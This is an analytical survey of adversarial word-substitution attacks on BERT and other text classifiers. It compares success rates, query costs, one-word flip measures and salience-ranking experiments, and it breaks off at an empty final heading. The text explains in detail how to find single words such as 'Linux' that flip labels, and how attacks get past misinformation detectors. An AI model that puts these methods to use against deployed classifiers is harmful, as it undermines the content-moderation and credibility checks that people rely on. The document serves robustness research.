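TextFooler's success rate against BERT on AG News is 86.7% when calculated from Jin and colleagues' accuracy figures, 65.2% in Xu and colleagues' test and 56.1% in Li, Zhang and colleagues' test. Much of the gap comes from differences in the rules for accepting an altered text.

Xu and colleagues required a similarity above 0.8. The altered AG News texts in Jin and colleagues' experiment had an average similarity of only 0.57, so many of them would probably have failed that test. TextFooler's own filter doesn't prevent this because, in the published pseudocode, it compares each new version with the previous one rather than with the original, so small changes can add up. This can't happen when only one word changes. A strict minimum similarity between the whole altered text and the original should therefore remove many-word successes first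 and raise the share of successful attacks that change only one word.

Rules on fluency can matter even more. Li, Zhang and colleagues added a filter to TextFooler that used a small language model to discard substitutes that didn't fit the sentence. Its success rate on AG News dropped from 56.1% to 23.1%. They also removed CLARE's rules one at a time:

| CLARE on AG News | Success rate | Similarity to original | Perplexity |
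|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | 79.1% | 0.76 | 86.0 |
| Without the similarity rule | 82.4% | 0.70 | 86.8 |
| Without the fluency rule | 95.7% | 0.61 | 162.8 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and the original stories averaged 62.8. Without the fluency rule, the attack almost always works, but the altered texts read much less like English. A success rate therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the rules, which have no obvious correct setting. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, point out that researchers have no easy way to choose a similarity threshold that guarantees an unchanged label.

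How the classifier was prepared also adds to the differences. Jin and colleagues removed punctuation from the stories, but Li, Zhang and colleagues kept it because they found that removing it made the model easier to attack.

The number of queries an attack needs also matters, because public services often limit requests. On AG News, TextFooler used an average of 357 queries per story and BERT-Attack 213, while an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm used 3,495. On film reviews, CLARE needed an average of 1,460 per text, according to Xu and colleagues, because it tests candidates at every position before making its first edit. These attacks could keep querying the classifier until they succeeded or ran out of words.

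TextFooler uses 44 of its 357 queries to rank the words of a 43-word story. The other 313 go to changing nine or ten words, or about 33 queries per word. By this rough calculation, a limit of 100 queries would let the program finish only one or two words, so it would lose most of its many-word successes and keep most of its one-word ones. A limit would not stop an attacker who knows the training data, because, as Przybyła and colleagues note, such an attacker can train a substitute classifier and query that one freely.

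An attack that never queries the classifier may fail. In *Evasion Attacks*, a small student project, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) applied a fixed series of edits to spam messages, replacing letters with digits, adding spaces and attaching a polite phrase. None of the displayed messages got past a classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Because the edits did not depend on the classifier's output, this result is little evidence of how the classifier would hold up against an attack that uses that output to search for effective edits.

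### Other and larger models

BERT was harder to attack than earlier networks. TextFooler reduced accuracy on AG News to 1.5% for a convolutional network, 3.8% for an LSTM and 12.5% for BERT, and it had to change more words to attack BERT.

Xu and colleagues found small differences between BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa in their AG News tests. CLARE succeeded on 84.4% of texts against BERT, 88.1% against DistilBERT and 83.9% against RoBERTa, and its one-word success rate was between 30% and 33% on all three. The amount of training data made a larger difference in Li, Zhang and colleagues' tests. A BERT model trained on a tenth of AG News was only 2.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered texts than one trained on the full dataset, but CLARE's success rate was 96.1% against the former and 79.1% against the latter.

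Przybyła and colleagues built BODEGA, a benchmark that includes larger models. Its four two-class tasks are spotting hyperpartisan news, propaganda, rumours, and claims that the supplied evidence refutes. Each task has about 400 texts to attack. The benchmark runs eight attacks, including TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and BERT-Attack, against four classifiers: an LSTM, BERT, and versions of Google's open language model Gemma with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned BERT and both Gemma models for each task. The attacker sees the classifier's scores and knows its general design and training data, but not its weights.

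BODEGA has no similarity threshold. It gives each altered text a score between 0 and 1 instead:

score = F × M × C

F is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it didn't. M is a trained model's estimate of how much of the meaning is preserved. C is 1 minus the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the longer text. A successful attack that edits 5 of 250 characters and has a meaning score of 0.80 gets 1 × 0.80 × 0.98, or about 0.78. The benchmark averages the scores over all the texts, so failed attacks lower the average.

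The next table lists the score of the best attack on each classifier when the attacker wants unreliable content to pass as reliable. A higher score means a more vulnerable classifier.

| Task | LSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

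Przybyła and colleagues report that attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. That figure comes from fact checking, where Gemma did worst relative to BERT, with attack scores of 0.52 and 0.41 respectively. Because the score combines label flips with similarity, this doesn't mean that 27% more texts changed label. When any change from the classifier's original label counted as a success, Gemma 7B was easier to attack than BERT on fact checking, about equal on rumours, and harder on the other two tasks. The results support the claim that a larger model is not reliably safer, but they don't show that larger models are generally weaker.

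Some attacks in this benchmark also succeeded by changing one word. The LSTM classified a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" as propaganda with 95% confidence. After 26 attempts, BERT-Attack changed "Despite" to "Given", and the LSTM no longer classified the sentence as propaganda.

It is unclear how far the comparison carries over to news topics, because none of the four tasks is topic classification and both Gemma models date from 2024 and are small by 2026 standards. The closest task is hyperpartisan news, where the classifier judges the slant of whole news articles. On that task Gemma 7B was the hardest of the four models to attack, and the best attack on it took an average of 2,313 queries per article, compared with 754 for BERT.

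## Trying every word in the vocabulary

TextFooler, BAE and CLARE each test a limited set of candidate words, so their results give only a minimum for the number of one-word flips. To count them all, Xu and colleagues at MIT put every whole word in BERT's vocabulary into every position of about 1,000 news stories and recorded which words changed the label.

### Flip capability and one-word robustness

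The count uses only stories that the classifier labels correctly. Let there be N such stories and V words in the vocabulary. For story i and word w, replace each word of the story in turn with w. An average story gives 43 altered texts, one per position. Then define:

A(i, w) = 1 if at least one of these altered texts gets a wrong label, and 0 otherwise

The flip capability of a word, κ, is the share of stories that it can flip:

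κ(w) = [A(1, w) + … + A(N, w)] / N

The one-word robustness of the classifier, ρ, is the share of story-word pairs in which no placement of the word changes the label:

ρ = (number of pairs with A = 0) / (N × V)

There are N × V pairs in total, and each word w accounts for N × κ(w) pairs with A = 1. Subtracting these from the total gives:

ρ = [N × V − N × (κ(1) + … + κ(V))] / (N × V) = 1 − [κ(1) + … + κ(V)] / V

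So ρ equals 1 minus the average κ.

Here is an invented example with three stories and a vocabulary of four words. A 1 means that the word can flip the story.

| Story | "online" | "Linux" | "goalkeeper" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's profit climbs (Business) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minister quits after dispute (World) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Striker scores twice in final (Sports) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
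| κ | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The average κ is (1/3 + 2/3 + 1/3 + 0) / 4 = 1/3, so ρ is 2/3. Counting the zeros gives the same answer, since 8 of the 12 pairs are safe. An attacker could still flip all three stories, because each has at least one word that works. A high ρ therefore doesn't imply a low attack success rate. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, ρ could be 99.9% even if every story had 20 words that flip it.

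The "goalkeeper" flip in this example is not an error, because the altered story is about sport. κ still counts the flip, because κ is defined by comparing the new prediction with the old label.

### Brute force and a faster estimate

Xu and colleagues excluded punctuation marks and word fragments from the count, which reduced the vocabulary from about 30,000 entries to 20,000, so a 43-word story allows 860,000 swaps. The whole AG News count took 197 hours on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor. At 720 seconds per story, doing the same for all 120,000 training stories would take 24,000 hours, or almost three years.

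They therefore designed a faster method, EUBA (efficient upper bound algorithm), which works through the stories one by one:

1. Make one copy of the story per position, with the mask symbol in place of the word there. Run the classifier forward and backward on each copy.
2. Use the first-order estimate to predict, for every word w at every position, the log probability of the true label: log p(y | masked story) + g · [e(w) − e(mask)], where g is the gradient at the mask.
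3. Sort all the swaps so that the lowest predictions come first, and run the classifier on them in that order. Once a word has flipped the story, skip its other positions. Stop after m failures in a row.
4. Sort the words by how many earlier stories with the same true label they have flipped. Try each word that hasn't yet flipped this story, but only at its most promising position. Stop again after m failures in a row.

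The fourth step can catch words that the gradient estimate ranks too low. If adding "Linux" has already changed the predicted label of 200 Business stories, it is worth trying on the next one even when its gradient rank is poor.

The default value of m is 512. For a story that no word can flip, EUBA needs 43 forward and backward passes and 1,024 further forward passes. Stories that are easy to flip take longer, because every success resets the count of failures. On film reviews, which average 32 words, EUBA used 12,242 queries per text, about 2% of the 640,000 possible swaps.

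EUBA can miss flips but can't report false ones, since the classifier confirms each one. Its estimates of κ are therefore too low, if anything, and its estimates of ρ too high. On AG News, EUBA gave a ρ of 91.5% and brute force gave 90.9%. The corresponding average κ values are 8.5% and 9.1%, so EUBA found about 93% of the flipping pairs, assuming that both figures come from the same stories. On film reviews the same calculation gives only 84%. Raising m closes the gap but takes more computing. Xu and colleagues also tried checking each word only at its most promising position in the third step. For the same computing time, the result was further from brute force, so the estimate doesn't always pick the right position for a word.

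### How many words can flip a story

The brute-force count covered the BERT news classifier and, for comparison, the BERT classifier of film reviews.

| | News topics (AG News) | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | 197 hours | 115 hours |
| κ that 95% of words reach or exceed | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| κ reported for the top 0.1% of words | 38.7% | 49.4% |
| Average κ | 9.1% | 16.2% |
| ρ | 90.9% | 83.8% |

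An average κ of 9.1% means that, for the average news story, about 1,800 of the 20,000 words can change the label when swapped in at the right position. A word counts if it succeeds at just one of 43 positions, so the share of individual swaps that work could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 9.1%.

Perhaps the most surprising result is that nearly every word in the vocabulary, including thousands with no link to any news topic, can flip at least 6.5% of the stories. A likely explanation is that a small group of stories flips almost regardless of the new word, either because the label depends on one original word or because the classifier was already close to undecided. If the same 6.5% of stories flipped for nearly every word, they would account for about two thirds of all flipping pairs. Xu and colleagues don't report how the flips were distributed over the stories, so this explanation is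 a guess.

These weak, widespread flips fit the view that a classifier will always get some of its many possible inputs wrong, more or less at random. The strongest words fit this view less well, because they flip several times as many stories and share a clear theme.

### The strongest words

"Linux" has a κ of 49% on AG News, although according to the table the top 0.1% of words can change "as much as" 38.7% of the stories. The top 0.1% of 20,000 words is 20 words, and "Linux" is among the top ten. The figures are consistent if 38.7% is a cut-off, meaning that each of the 20 strongest words flips at least that share. This reading is likely because the 6.5% in the same sentence is also a cut-off, but Xu and colleagues don't explain the difference. EUBA's errors can't explain it, because they would make the figure for "Linux" too low.

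In the MIT news article on the work, Chandler writes instead that a tenth of 1% of the vocabulary could account for almost half of all label reversals in some applications. This seems to confuse the share of texts that one word can flip with the share of all flips that the strongest words cause. Even if the 20 strongest words flipped every news story, they would cause only about 1% of all flips, because the other 19,980 words each flip 9% of stories on average.

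Seven of the ten strongest words on AG News relate to technology, which limits their κ. Putting "Linux" in a Sci/Tech story gives the classifier more evidence for the label it already assigns, so it should rarely cause an error there. About a quarter of AG News stories are Sci/Tech, so the practical ceiling on κ is near 75%. If "Linux" flips almost no Sci/Tech stories, its κ of 49% means it flips about two thirds of the others.

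The maximum possible flip rate is lower for film reviews, which have only two classes. The ten strongest words are mostly negatives such as "never", which should mainly flip positive reviews. If half the reviews are positive, the reported 49.4% means the strongest words can flip nearly all the positive ones. So the news classifier may be harder to flip, but comparing the top values directly (38.7% for news and 49.4% for film reviews) understates the difference.

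Xu and colleagues also sorted the 1,000 strongest words for each task by part of speech.

| Part of speech | News topics | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 899 | 516 |
| Verbs | 41 | 330 |
| Adjectives | 55 | 104 |
| Adverbs | 5 | 44 |

The two classifiers share a vocabulary, so the gap between 899 and 516 nouns must come from the task. News topics depend on what a story is about, which nouns usually name, while opinions also depend on verbs and adjectives. The figure of 899 out of 1,000 would mean little by itself, because many words in any English vocabulary are nouns.

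Researchers had already found inputs that work on many texts. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes universal triggers, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2019. A trigger is a sequence of word pieces that leads a classifier to one particular prediction when an attacker adds it to any text in a dataset. The attacker leaves the original words in place, so a trigger can flip a label only through the text it adds. A high-κ word is close to a one-word trigger, except that it replaces another word.

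### Taking strong words out and putting them in

Swapping in "Linux" also removes a word, so a high κ doesn't by itself prove that the added word caused the flips. A rough control is the average word, which flips 9.1% of stories when placed wherever it does the most damage. Even if "Linux" flipped that many stories merely by displacing something important, that would explain less than a fifth of its 49%. Adding "Linux" therefore probably caused most of its flips.

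Deleting the ten strongest words from AG News stories that contained them, as in the removal test described earlier, barely changed accuracy, while inserting them into other stories reduced it severely. The classifier initially got nearly 100% of both sets right because it had trained on them.

One fixed contribution from a word can produce both results. Take a classifier with two classes, Sci/Tech and Business, and suppose that "Linux" always adds 4 to the score in favor of Sci/Tech:

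| | Software story with "Linux" | Business story with "Linux" planted |
|---|---|---|
| Margin without "Linux" | 6 for Sci/Tech | 3 for Business |
| Margin with "Linux" | 10 for Sci/Tech | 1 for Sci/Tech |
| Probability of Sci/Tech without "Linux" | 0.998 | 0.05 |
| Probability of Sci/Tech with "Linux" | 0.99995 | 0.73 |
| Deletion score of "Linux" | 0.002 | 0.68 |

In the software story, words like "kernel", "server" and "release" already determine the label, so the deletion score of "Linux" is almost zero. In the business story, "Linux" makes the same contribution, but it outweighs all the other words. A word's deletion score in its usual context can therefore be a very poor predictor of its flip capability elsewhere. To find such words, an attacker has to test them in stories on other topics, and κ measures how well they flip labels there.

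Xu and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies too much on high-κ words. They argue that changing one word to "Linux" doesn't turn a sports or business story into a technology story, and that the classifier has probably learned a superficial correlation. That seems right for the cases where the word was planted. But "Linux" is good evidence for Sci/Tech in most stories where it occurs, and a human reader would use it too. The problem is that one word can outweigh 42 others that point to a different topic. The test also suggests that the classifier could rely less on these words without losing much accuracy, at least on news.

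The result for film reviews was less clear. Deleting the strongest words hurt accuracy more, though it stayed above 70% for eight of the ten. But Xu and colleagues assumed that deleting a word never changes the true label, which is doubtful for a word like "never". If "I would never watch it again" becomes "I would watch it again", the review becomes positive, and a classifier is right to change its answer. Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from counting correct answers as errors. The assumption is much safer for news, because a story about an operating system is usually still about technology without the word "Linux".

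The main weakness of the news result is its use of training stories. A classifier tends to be more confident about texts it has trained on, which can keep a label from changing when a word is deleted. On AG News the effect is probably modest, since EUBA's estimate of ρ was 91.5% on training stories and 90.1% on test stories. On film reviews it fell from 86.4% to 77.2%. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because deleting a word can lower the classifier's confidence without changing any label.

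### What κ leaves out

The definition of κ does not require the altered text to be fluent or to keep its meaning. If inserting "Linux" flips the retailer headline only as "Retailer's profit climbs Linux holiday sales beat forecasts", the flip still counts. With 43 positions to choose from, a word often causes a flip in at least one of them. The 49% for "Linux" is therefore an upper bound on the share of these stories an attacker could flip with that word while keeping the text convincing.

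The count also leaves out many surnames, product names and technical terms that an attacker could use, because the 20,000 entries are all single word pieces. Both measures are specific to one classifier and one dataset. Xu and colleagues note that κ has to be computed again for each new task, and they didn't test large language models.

### SP-Attack

To turn high-κ words into usable adversarial examples, Xu and colleagues built SP-Attack (the letters stand for single-word perturbation). It first uses EUBA to find the 50 words with the highest κ. For each story it then considers putting each of these words at each position, which gives 2,150 candidate texts for a story of 43 words. It draws candidates from this pool and runs the classifier on them until 50 have changed the label or the pool is empty. Among the successful candidates, it returns the one with the highest score:

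score = 3 × similarity − 20 × (perplexity of the altered text / perplexity of the original)

The perplexity comes from a BERT language model. The weights strongly favor fluency. Raising similarity from 0.8 to 1.0 adds 0.6 points, and a perplexity increase equal to 3% of the original value subtracts the same amount. The program will therefore usually return the most natural-sounding flip, even if another is closer to the original in meaning.

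SP-Attack had an 82.7% success rate against BERT on AG News, close to CLARE's 84.4%, although CLARE could change as many words as it needed. When Xu and colleagues tightened the limits on similarity and perplexity for all the attacks, SP-Attack still did about as well as the others or better, and human raters gave the attacks similar scores for fluency.

The 50 words must also do more than push stories towards Sci/Tech. If they flipped every World, Sports and Business story and no others, the success rate would be about 75%, not 82.7%. SP-Attack must therefore have flipped roughly a third or more of the Sci/Tech stories, perhaps by using the strong words unrelated to technology or by removing a word that the label depended on.

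The comparison with CLARE isn't quite on equal terms, because SP-Attack has information that the black-box attacks lack. EUBA needs the classifier's gradients, so someone with white-box access has to prepare the list. Xu and colleagues imagine an insider who computes the strongest words and leaks them. Anyone with the list can then run the rest of the attack using only the predicted labels, whereas TextFooler also needs the confidence scores.

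The preparation takes many queries, but the attacker does it only once. On film reviews, SP-Attack used 470 queries per text after preparation, compared with 1,460 for CLARE. If the preparation covers 1,000 texts at 12,242 queries each, SP-Attack uses fewer queries in total than CLARE after about 12,000 attacks. A smaller sample would probably be enough to find only the strongest words, since a word that changes the predicted label of 40% of stories stands out after a few dozen.

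Before the full count, Xu's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*, had proposed replacing one word with a word of "high adversarial capacity", mainly to avoid the long searches of earlier attacks. Searching for one-word replacements can also supply training examples for a defence.

### Robustness and success rate compared

Xu and colleagues argue that ρ measures robustness to one-word changes better than the attack success rate, which only reflects whether each text can be flipped. Their results for three news classifiers show how far the two measures can differ. They estimated ρ on test stories using EUBA.

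| Classifier | Accuracy | ρ | SP-Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.7% | 90.1% | 82.7% |
| DistilBERT | 94.0% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| RoBERTa | 93.9% | 92.8% | 78.7% |

DistilBERT is more robust than BERT as measured by ρ, but SP-Attack succeeds against it on more stories. ρ is based on the average of κ over 20,000 words, so it mostly reflects ordinary words, while an attacker uses only the strongest ones. Someone worried about accidental changes, such as a typing error that turns one word into another, might prefer ρ. The success rate and the highest values of κ are more relevant against a deliberate attacker.

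Most of the successful adversarial examples against misinformation classifiers in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) also changed only one word. This held for BERT, RoBERTa and a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads a text in both directions. The BiLSTM had the most successes with one to three changes, followed by BERT and then RoBERTa. With four or more changes the order reversed, probably because the attack had already flipped the weaker models' easy texts with fewer changes. The results pool several tasks, none of them news-topic classification, so they don't show how often one word was enough on any single task.

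## Controlled tests of whether salient words are the ones to replace

TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack all score the words of a story by how much the classifier depends on them, and replace the highest-scoring words first. The words they change are therefore salient by design, so their successes don't show whether replacing less salient words would work as well. Detectors can have the same bias because, as *RTD-Guard* (2026) points out, they often copy the attackers' ranking to find the words to check.

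Independent evidence has to come from attacks that don't favour salient words. An experimenter can keep an attack's substitutes and rules but shuffle the order in which it visits the words, try every position without any ranking, or have people choose the words. Salience matters if changing salient words flips more predictions than changing other words, for the same number of changed words or the same number of queries. The detection method *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) has a control of this kind, a comparison of three salience rankings with a random choice of words.

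### Shuffling the order

Jin and colleagues ran this control on TextFooler, attacking BERT on three tasks, including SNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They replaced the ranking with a random choice of words, but kept the share of changed words and the method of finding substitutes the same.

| Task | Accuracy before attack | After ranked attack | After random attack | Words changed |
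|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% | 22.0% |
| Short film reviews | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% | 16.7% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% | 18.5% |

On news, the ranked attack succeeded on 87% of the correctly classified stories and the random attack on 14%. This gap is wider than on the other two tasks and is the best evidence from news data that BERT depends much more on some words in a story than on others.

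Two features of the control may exaggerate the gap. Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's whole ranking step, which also discards function words such as "the" and "of". If 17 of the 43 words in a story are function words and the random version could pick them, about four in ten picks were probably wasted. Some of the benefit of ranking would then come from skipping function words, which requires no knowledge of the classifier. The 22% is also an average. The ranked attack stops early on easy stories and changes many more words on hard ones, so a random attack that stopped at 22% on every story would stop too soon on the hard ones.

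Li, Ma and colleagues tested BERT-Attack differently, adding a reversed order that starts with the least salient word. They used MNLI, another set of sentence pairs, on which BERT's accuracy was 85.1% before the attack.

| Order of replacement | Accuracy after attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Most salient first | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Random | 20.2% | 12.2% |
| Least salient first | 27.2% | 15.0% |

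The attack succeeded on 68% of the correctly classified pairs even when it tried words in the worst possible order, compared with 91% for the best order. It could make up for a bad order by changing more words. If the percentages of words changed refer to the second sentence of each pair, which averages 11 words, the attack changed about one word with the best order and fewer than two with the worst. In texts this short, it soon reaches the important words whatever the order.

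Some of those flips may also be correct answers. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the first sentence describes a kid with a red hat who is running. "A kid is running" follows from it, but "a girl is running" does not, so a model is right to change its answer after this swap. Such cases would raise the success rate of every order and narrow the differences between them.

The two experiments found effects of different sizes mainly because they limit the attacker differently. The ranking matters a great deal when the number of changes is fixed, but without that limit, a bad ranking mostly means the attacker has to make more changes. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) found an effect between the two in attacks on detectors of machine-written text, where choosing the words at random lowered the success rate by about 21 points.

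### Searching with the same substitutes

New attacks often introduce a new search method and a new source of substitutes together, so a higher success rate could come from either. Yoo and colleagues separated the two by running every search method on the same substitutes with the same rules, including a limit of one change per word. They took substitutes from three sources: word vectors that place synonyms close together, WordNet, and HowNet, a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning.

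The table lists success rates against BERT for three of the methods. Greedy search does not use salience. It tries every allowed substitute at every position, keeps the best change, and repeats the process.

| Task | Substitutes | Random order | Deletion ranking | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Word vectors | 17.6% | 17.0% | 20.6% |
| Short film reviews | WordNet | 53.4% | 54.0% | 59.4% |
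| Short film reviews | HowNet | 48.8% | 53.6% | 78.6% |
| Yelp reviews | Word vectors | 29.9% | 33.7% | 39.5% |
| Yelp reviews | WordNet | 53.9% | 54.3% | 63.2% |
| Yelp reviews | HowNet | 72.3% | 91.9% | 93.2% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Word vectors | 18.3% | 18.5% | 19.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | WordNet | 46.2% | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | HowNet | 82.6% | 84.8% | 87.3% |

In four of the nine rows, deletion ranking beat random order by less than one point, and in one row it did worse. It helped a lot only on Yelp reviews with HowNet, where the texts are long and the attack has many substitutes. Greedy search beat deletion ranking in every row. On short film reviews with HowNet, deletion ranking was 5 points better than random order, and greedy search was another 25 points better.

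The best position for a swap therefore depends heavily on the new word, which a deletion score does not take into account. The same experiment also compared two ways of ranking words, using substitutes from HowNet on short film reviews. Attacks that ranked words by salience alone, measured by replacing each word with an unknown-word marker, succeeded on 53.6% of the reviews. Attacks that used the PWWS ranking, which also counts the effect of the best substitute, succeeded on 73.6%.

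Greedy search used 3,668 queries per successful attack on Yelp reviews with HowNet, compared with 364 for deletion ranking and 279 for random order. When the attacker had only a handful of queries, random order did better than deletion ranking, because ranking uses one query per word before changing any words. With more queries, deletion ranking did better, and Yoo and colleagues conclude that the order does matter.

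*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) explains why the order made little difference in many of these tests. Under the strictest rule, which accepts only substitutes with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, the average word has 0.72 possible replacements. Words with at least one have fewer than three on average. With so few options, an attack can try nearly all of them in any order.

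Berger and colleagues then removed the rules. Nearly every attack worked, so the order again had almost no effect on success. On short film reviews, deletion ranking succeeded on 99.8% of texts and random order on 99.6%. Deletion ranking changed 16.4% of the words, compared with 20.2% for random order and 9.2% for greedy search. In a 20-word review, deletion ranking would therefore change about 0.8 fewer words than random order, and greedy search about 2.2 fewer.

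The effect should be easiest to see between these extremes, where substitutes are plentiful but changes are limited. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested such a case with an attack that uses only the predicted label. Because deleting one word rarely changes the label, the attack estimates salience by masking random sets of words, recording the label each time, and fitting a linear model whose weights approximate each word's importance. An attack counted as successful only if it changed less than 10% of the words.

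On short film reviews, this ranking raised the success rate against BERT from 30.1% with random order to 39.3%. On SST-2, a second set of film-review sentences, it raised the rate from 32.1% to 36.5%. Random order therefore achieved 77% as many successes as the ranking on the first set and 88% as many on SST-2. The first set is the closest of these experiments to a one-word test, because its reviews average 18 words and the successful ranked attacks changed 5.6% of the words, or about one per review.

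### Tests on news stories

None of these matched comparisons used news topics, but a few other experiments did, mostly on networks older than BERT. The original PWWS tests on AG News compared replacing words in order of salience with replacing them in reading order, using the same substitutes. Against a word-level convolutional network, salience order lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 59.7%, and reading order lowered it to 60.7%. Against a character-level network, reading order lowered accuracy further than salience order did, to 58.5% compared with 62.5%, though it changed more words. Neither version had a fixed limit on the number of changes, so the similar results fit the pattern in the other experiments.

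Chen and Liu (2021), in *CRank*, compared several ways of ranking words on AG News, again without BERT. They attacked a convolutional network and an LSTM by altering characters inside the chosen words so that the model no longer recognised them. The attack therefore in effect removes words and adds none that point to another topic. Their standard ranking masks each word in turn and measures the fall in confidence. Their new ranking places the word alone between rows of masks and measures the model's confidence in the story's label. A third version masks the top word and then ranks the remaining words again.

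| Ranking | News (AG News) | Long film reviews (IMDb) | Short film reviews (SST-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word masked in the text | 51.5% | 73.2% | 75.9% |
| Each word scored alone | 59.4% | 62.8% | 75.6% |
| New ranking after each change | 69.4% | 84.5% | 80.9% |

On news, scoring each word alone found better targets than scoring it within the story. A likely reason is that news stories contain several words for the same topic, such as "profit" and "earnings", so masking them one at a time makes each seem less important than it is. Each gets a high score when scored alone. Ranking the words again after each change also solves the problem, since "earnings" becomes important once "profit" is gone. Ranking again helped most on news, with a gain of 18 points, compared with 11 and 5 on the two sets of film reviews.

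Chen and Liu use a phrase from a film review, "or doing last year's taxes with your ex-wife", to show that a single ranking at the start can miss the right combination because it can't predict how words act together. The model was 96% confident in its label. Masking "taxes" lowered this confidence most, followed by "year's", but masking both left it at 62%. "Ex-wife" ranked lowest of the three, yet masking it with "taxes" lowered the confidence to 49%, which changes the label in a two-class task.

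Zhu and colleagues also ran their full attack on BERT and AG News with a limit of 100 queries, and it succeeded on 14.6% of stories. Four other attacks, most of which begin by replacing words at random and then improve the result, succeeded on 9.8% to 13.7%. The successful attacks changed 2.9% of the words, or a little over one per story. The full attack beat the best of the others by less than one point, and the attacks differ in more than their use of salience.

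### People as attackers

Nobody programs human attackers to follow a ranking, but they may still have the selection problem. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, studied how people choose words, using data from an earlier experiment by Mozes and others, *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021). In that experiment, 43 crowdworkers altered 170 IMDb film reviews to mislead a RoBERTa model that classified 93.8% of such reviews correctly. They could only replace single words, and had to preserve the sentiment and grammar. Each worker made at least 15 rounds of changes per review and saw the model's new prediction after each round.

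The workers flipped the label of 48.8% of the reviews. TextFooler flipped 99.4% of the same reviews, but the workers needed only 10.9 queries on average to flip a label.

For the later analysis, Mozes and colleagues kept only the texts whose sentiment other workers judged unchanged. The average salience of the replaced words correlated with success at r = 0.26, and salience correlated with the loss of confidence from each round of changes at r = 0.12. But workers tended to replace more salient words only slightly earlier (r = −0.05), a correlation that accounts for about a quarter of one percent of the variation.

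The workers could see the ranking, however, because the interface coloured each word according to its salience to make the task easier. They could switch the colours off, and Mozes and colleagues can't be certain whether the workers used them. The near-zero correlation with order suggests that the workers didn't go down the list from the top, as TextFooler does. They may still have used the colours to choose among words they were already considering.

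The correlation with success could have another cause, even without the colours. It is measured across different reviews, and reviews that are easy to flip tend to have higher deletion scores across their words. Suppose one word adds 1 to the margin. If the margin is 4, deleting the word lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.95, a score of 0.03. If the margin is 1, the same deletion lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.50, a score of 0.23. A review near the decision boundary would therefore have both more salient words and more successful attacks, whichever words the worker chose. Comparing salient and less salient words within the same review would avoid this problem.

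### Does the classifier judge by only a few words?

BERT-Attack changed only 4.4% of the words in IMDb reviews. From results like this, Li, Ma and colleagues infer that the model tends to judge long texts by only a few words, unlike a human reader. The inference concerns reviews, and the low percentage partly reflects their length:

| Texts | Average words | Share changed | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
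| News topics (AG News) | 43 | 15.4% | 6.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 157 | 4.1% | 6.4 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 215 | 4.4% | 9.5 |
| Real and fake news articles | 885 | 1.1% | 9.7 |

The number of changes hardly grows with text length. This gives the inference some support, because a model that averaged the evidence from every word would need more changes in longer texts. But the four tasks also differ in subject and number of classes.

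Flipping a label with a few changes also doesn't show how the model reached its original decision. In a hypothetical 215-word review where every word adds 0.02 to the margin, the total is 4.3. If an attacker replaces nine words with substitutes that each contribute −0.5, the margin becomes 206 × 0.02 − 9 × 0.5 = −0.38. The label flips because the nine new words outweigh the remaining 206, even though the original decision depended equally on all 215.

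Shuffling the order can distinguish these cases. In the imaginary review, every original word has the same deletion score, so a ranking couldn't help. On AG News, ranking helped a great deal, so BERT weighs the words of a news story unevenly. But BERT-Attack still had to change about one word in seven, and Chen and Liu's results suggest that, at least for older networks, a story still contains other evidence after its top word is removed. The inference therefore fits long reviews better than short news stories.

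### How much comes from the method

The attack method alone can explain why the replaced words are salient. The classifier's contribution shows in how much ranking words by salience helps the attack. On AG News, with the number of changes held fixed, TextFooler succeeded about six times as often with its ranking as without it, although the treatment of function words may account for part of that difference. When attacks could keep changing words, the ranking mostly reduced the number of changes, and the choice of replacement word often mattered more than the choice of position.

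For one-word flips, the only close comparison is on film reviews, where choosing words at random achieved most of the successes that ranking them did. No equivalent exists for BERT on news topics. Xu and colleagues' brute-force run could supply one, because it tried every word at every position. κ groups the results by inserted word, but grouping them by replaced word would show how often the flips occur at the most salient position. If salience made no difference, that position would account for about 1 in 43 of the successful swaps.

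## Where a word's influence comes from

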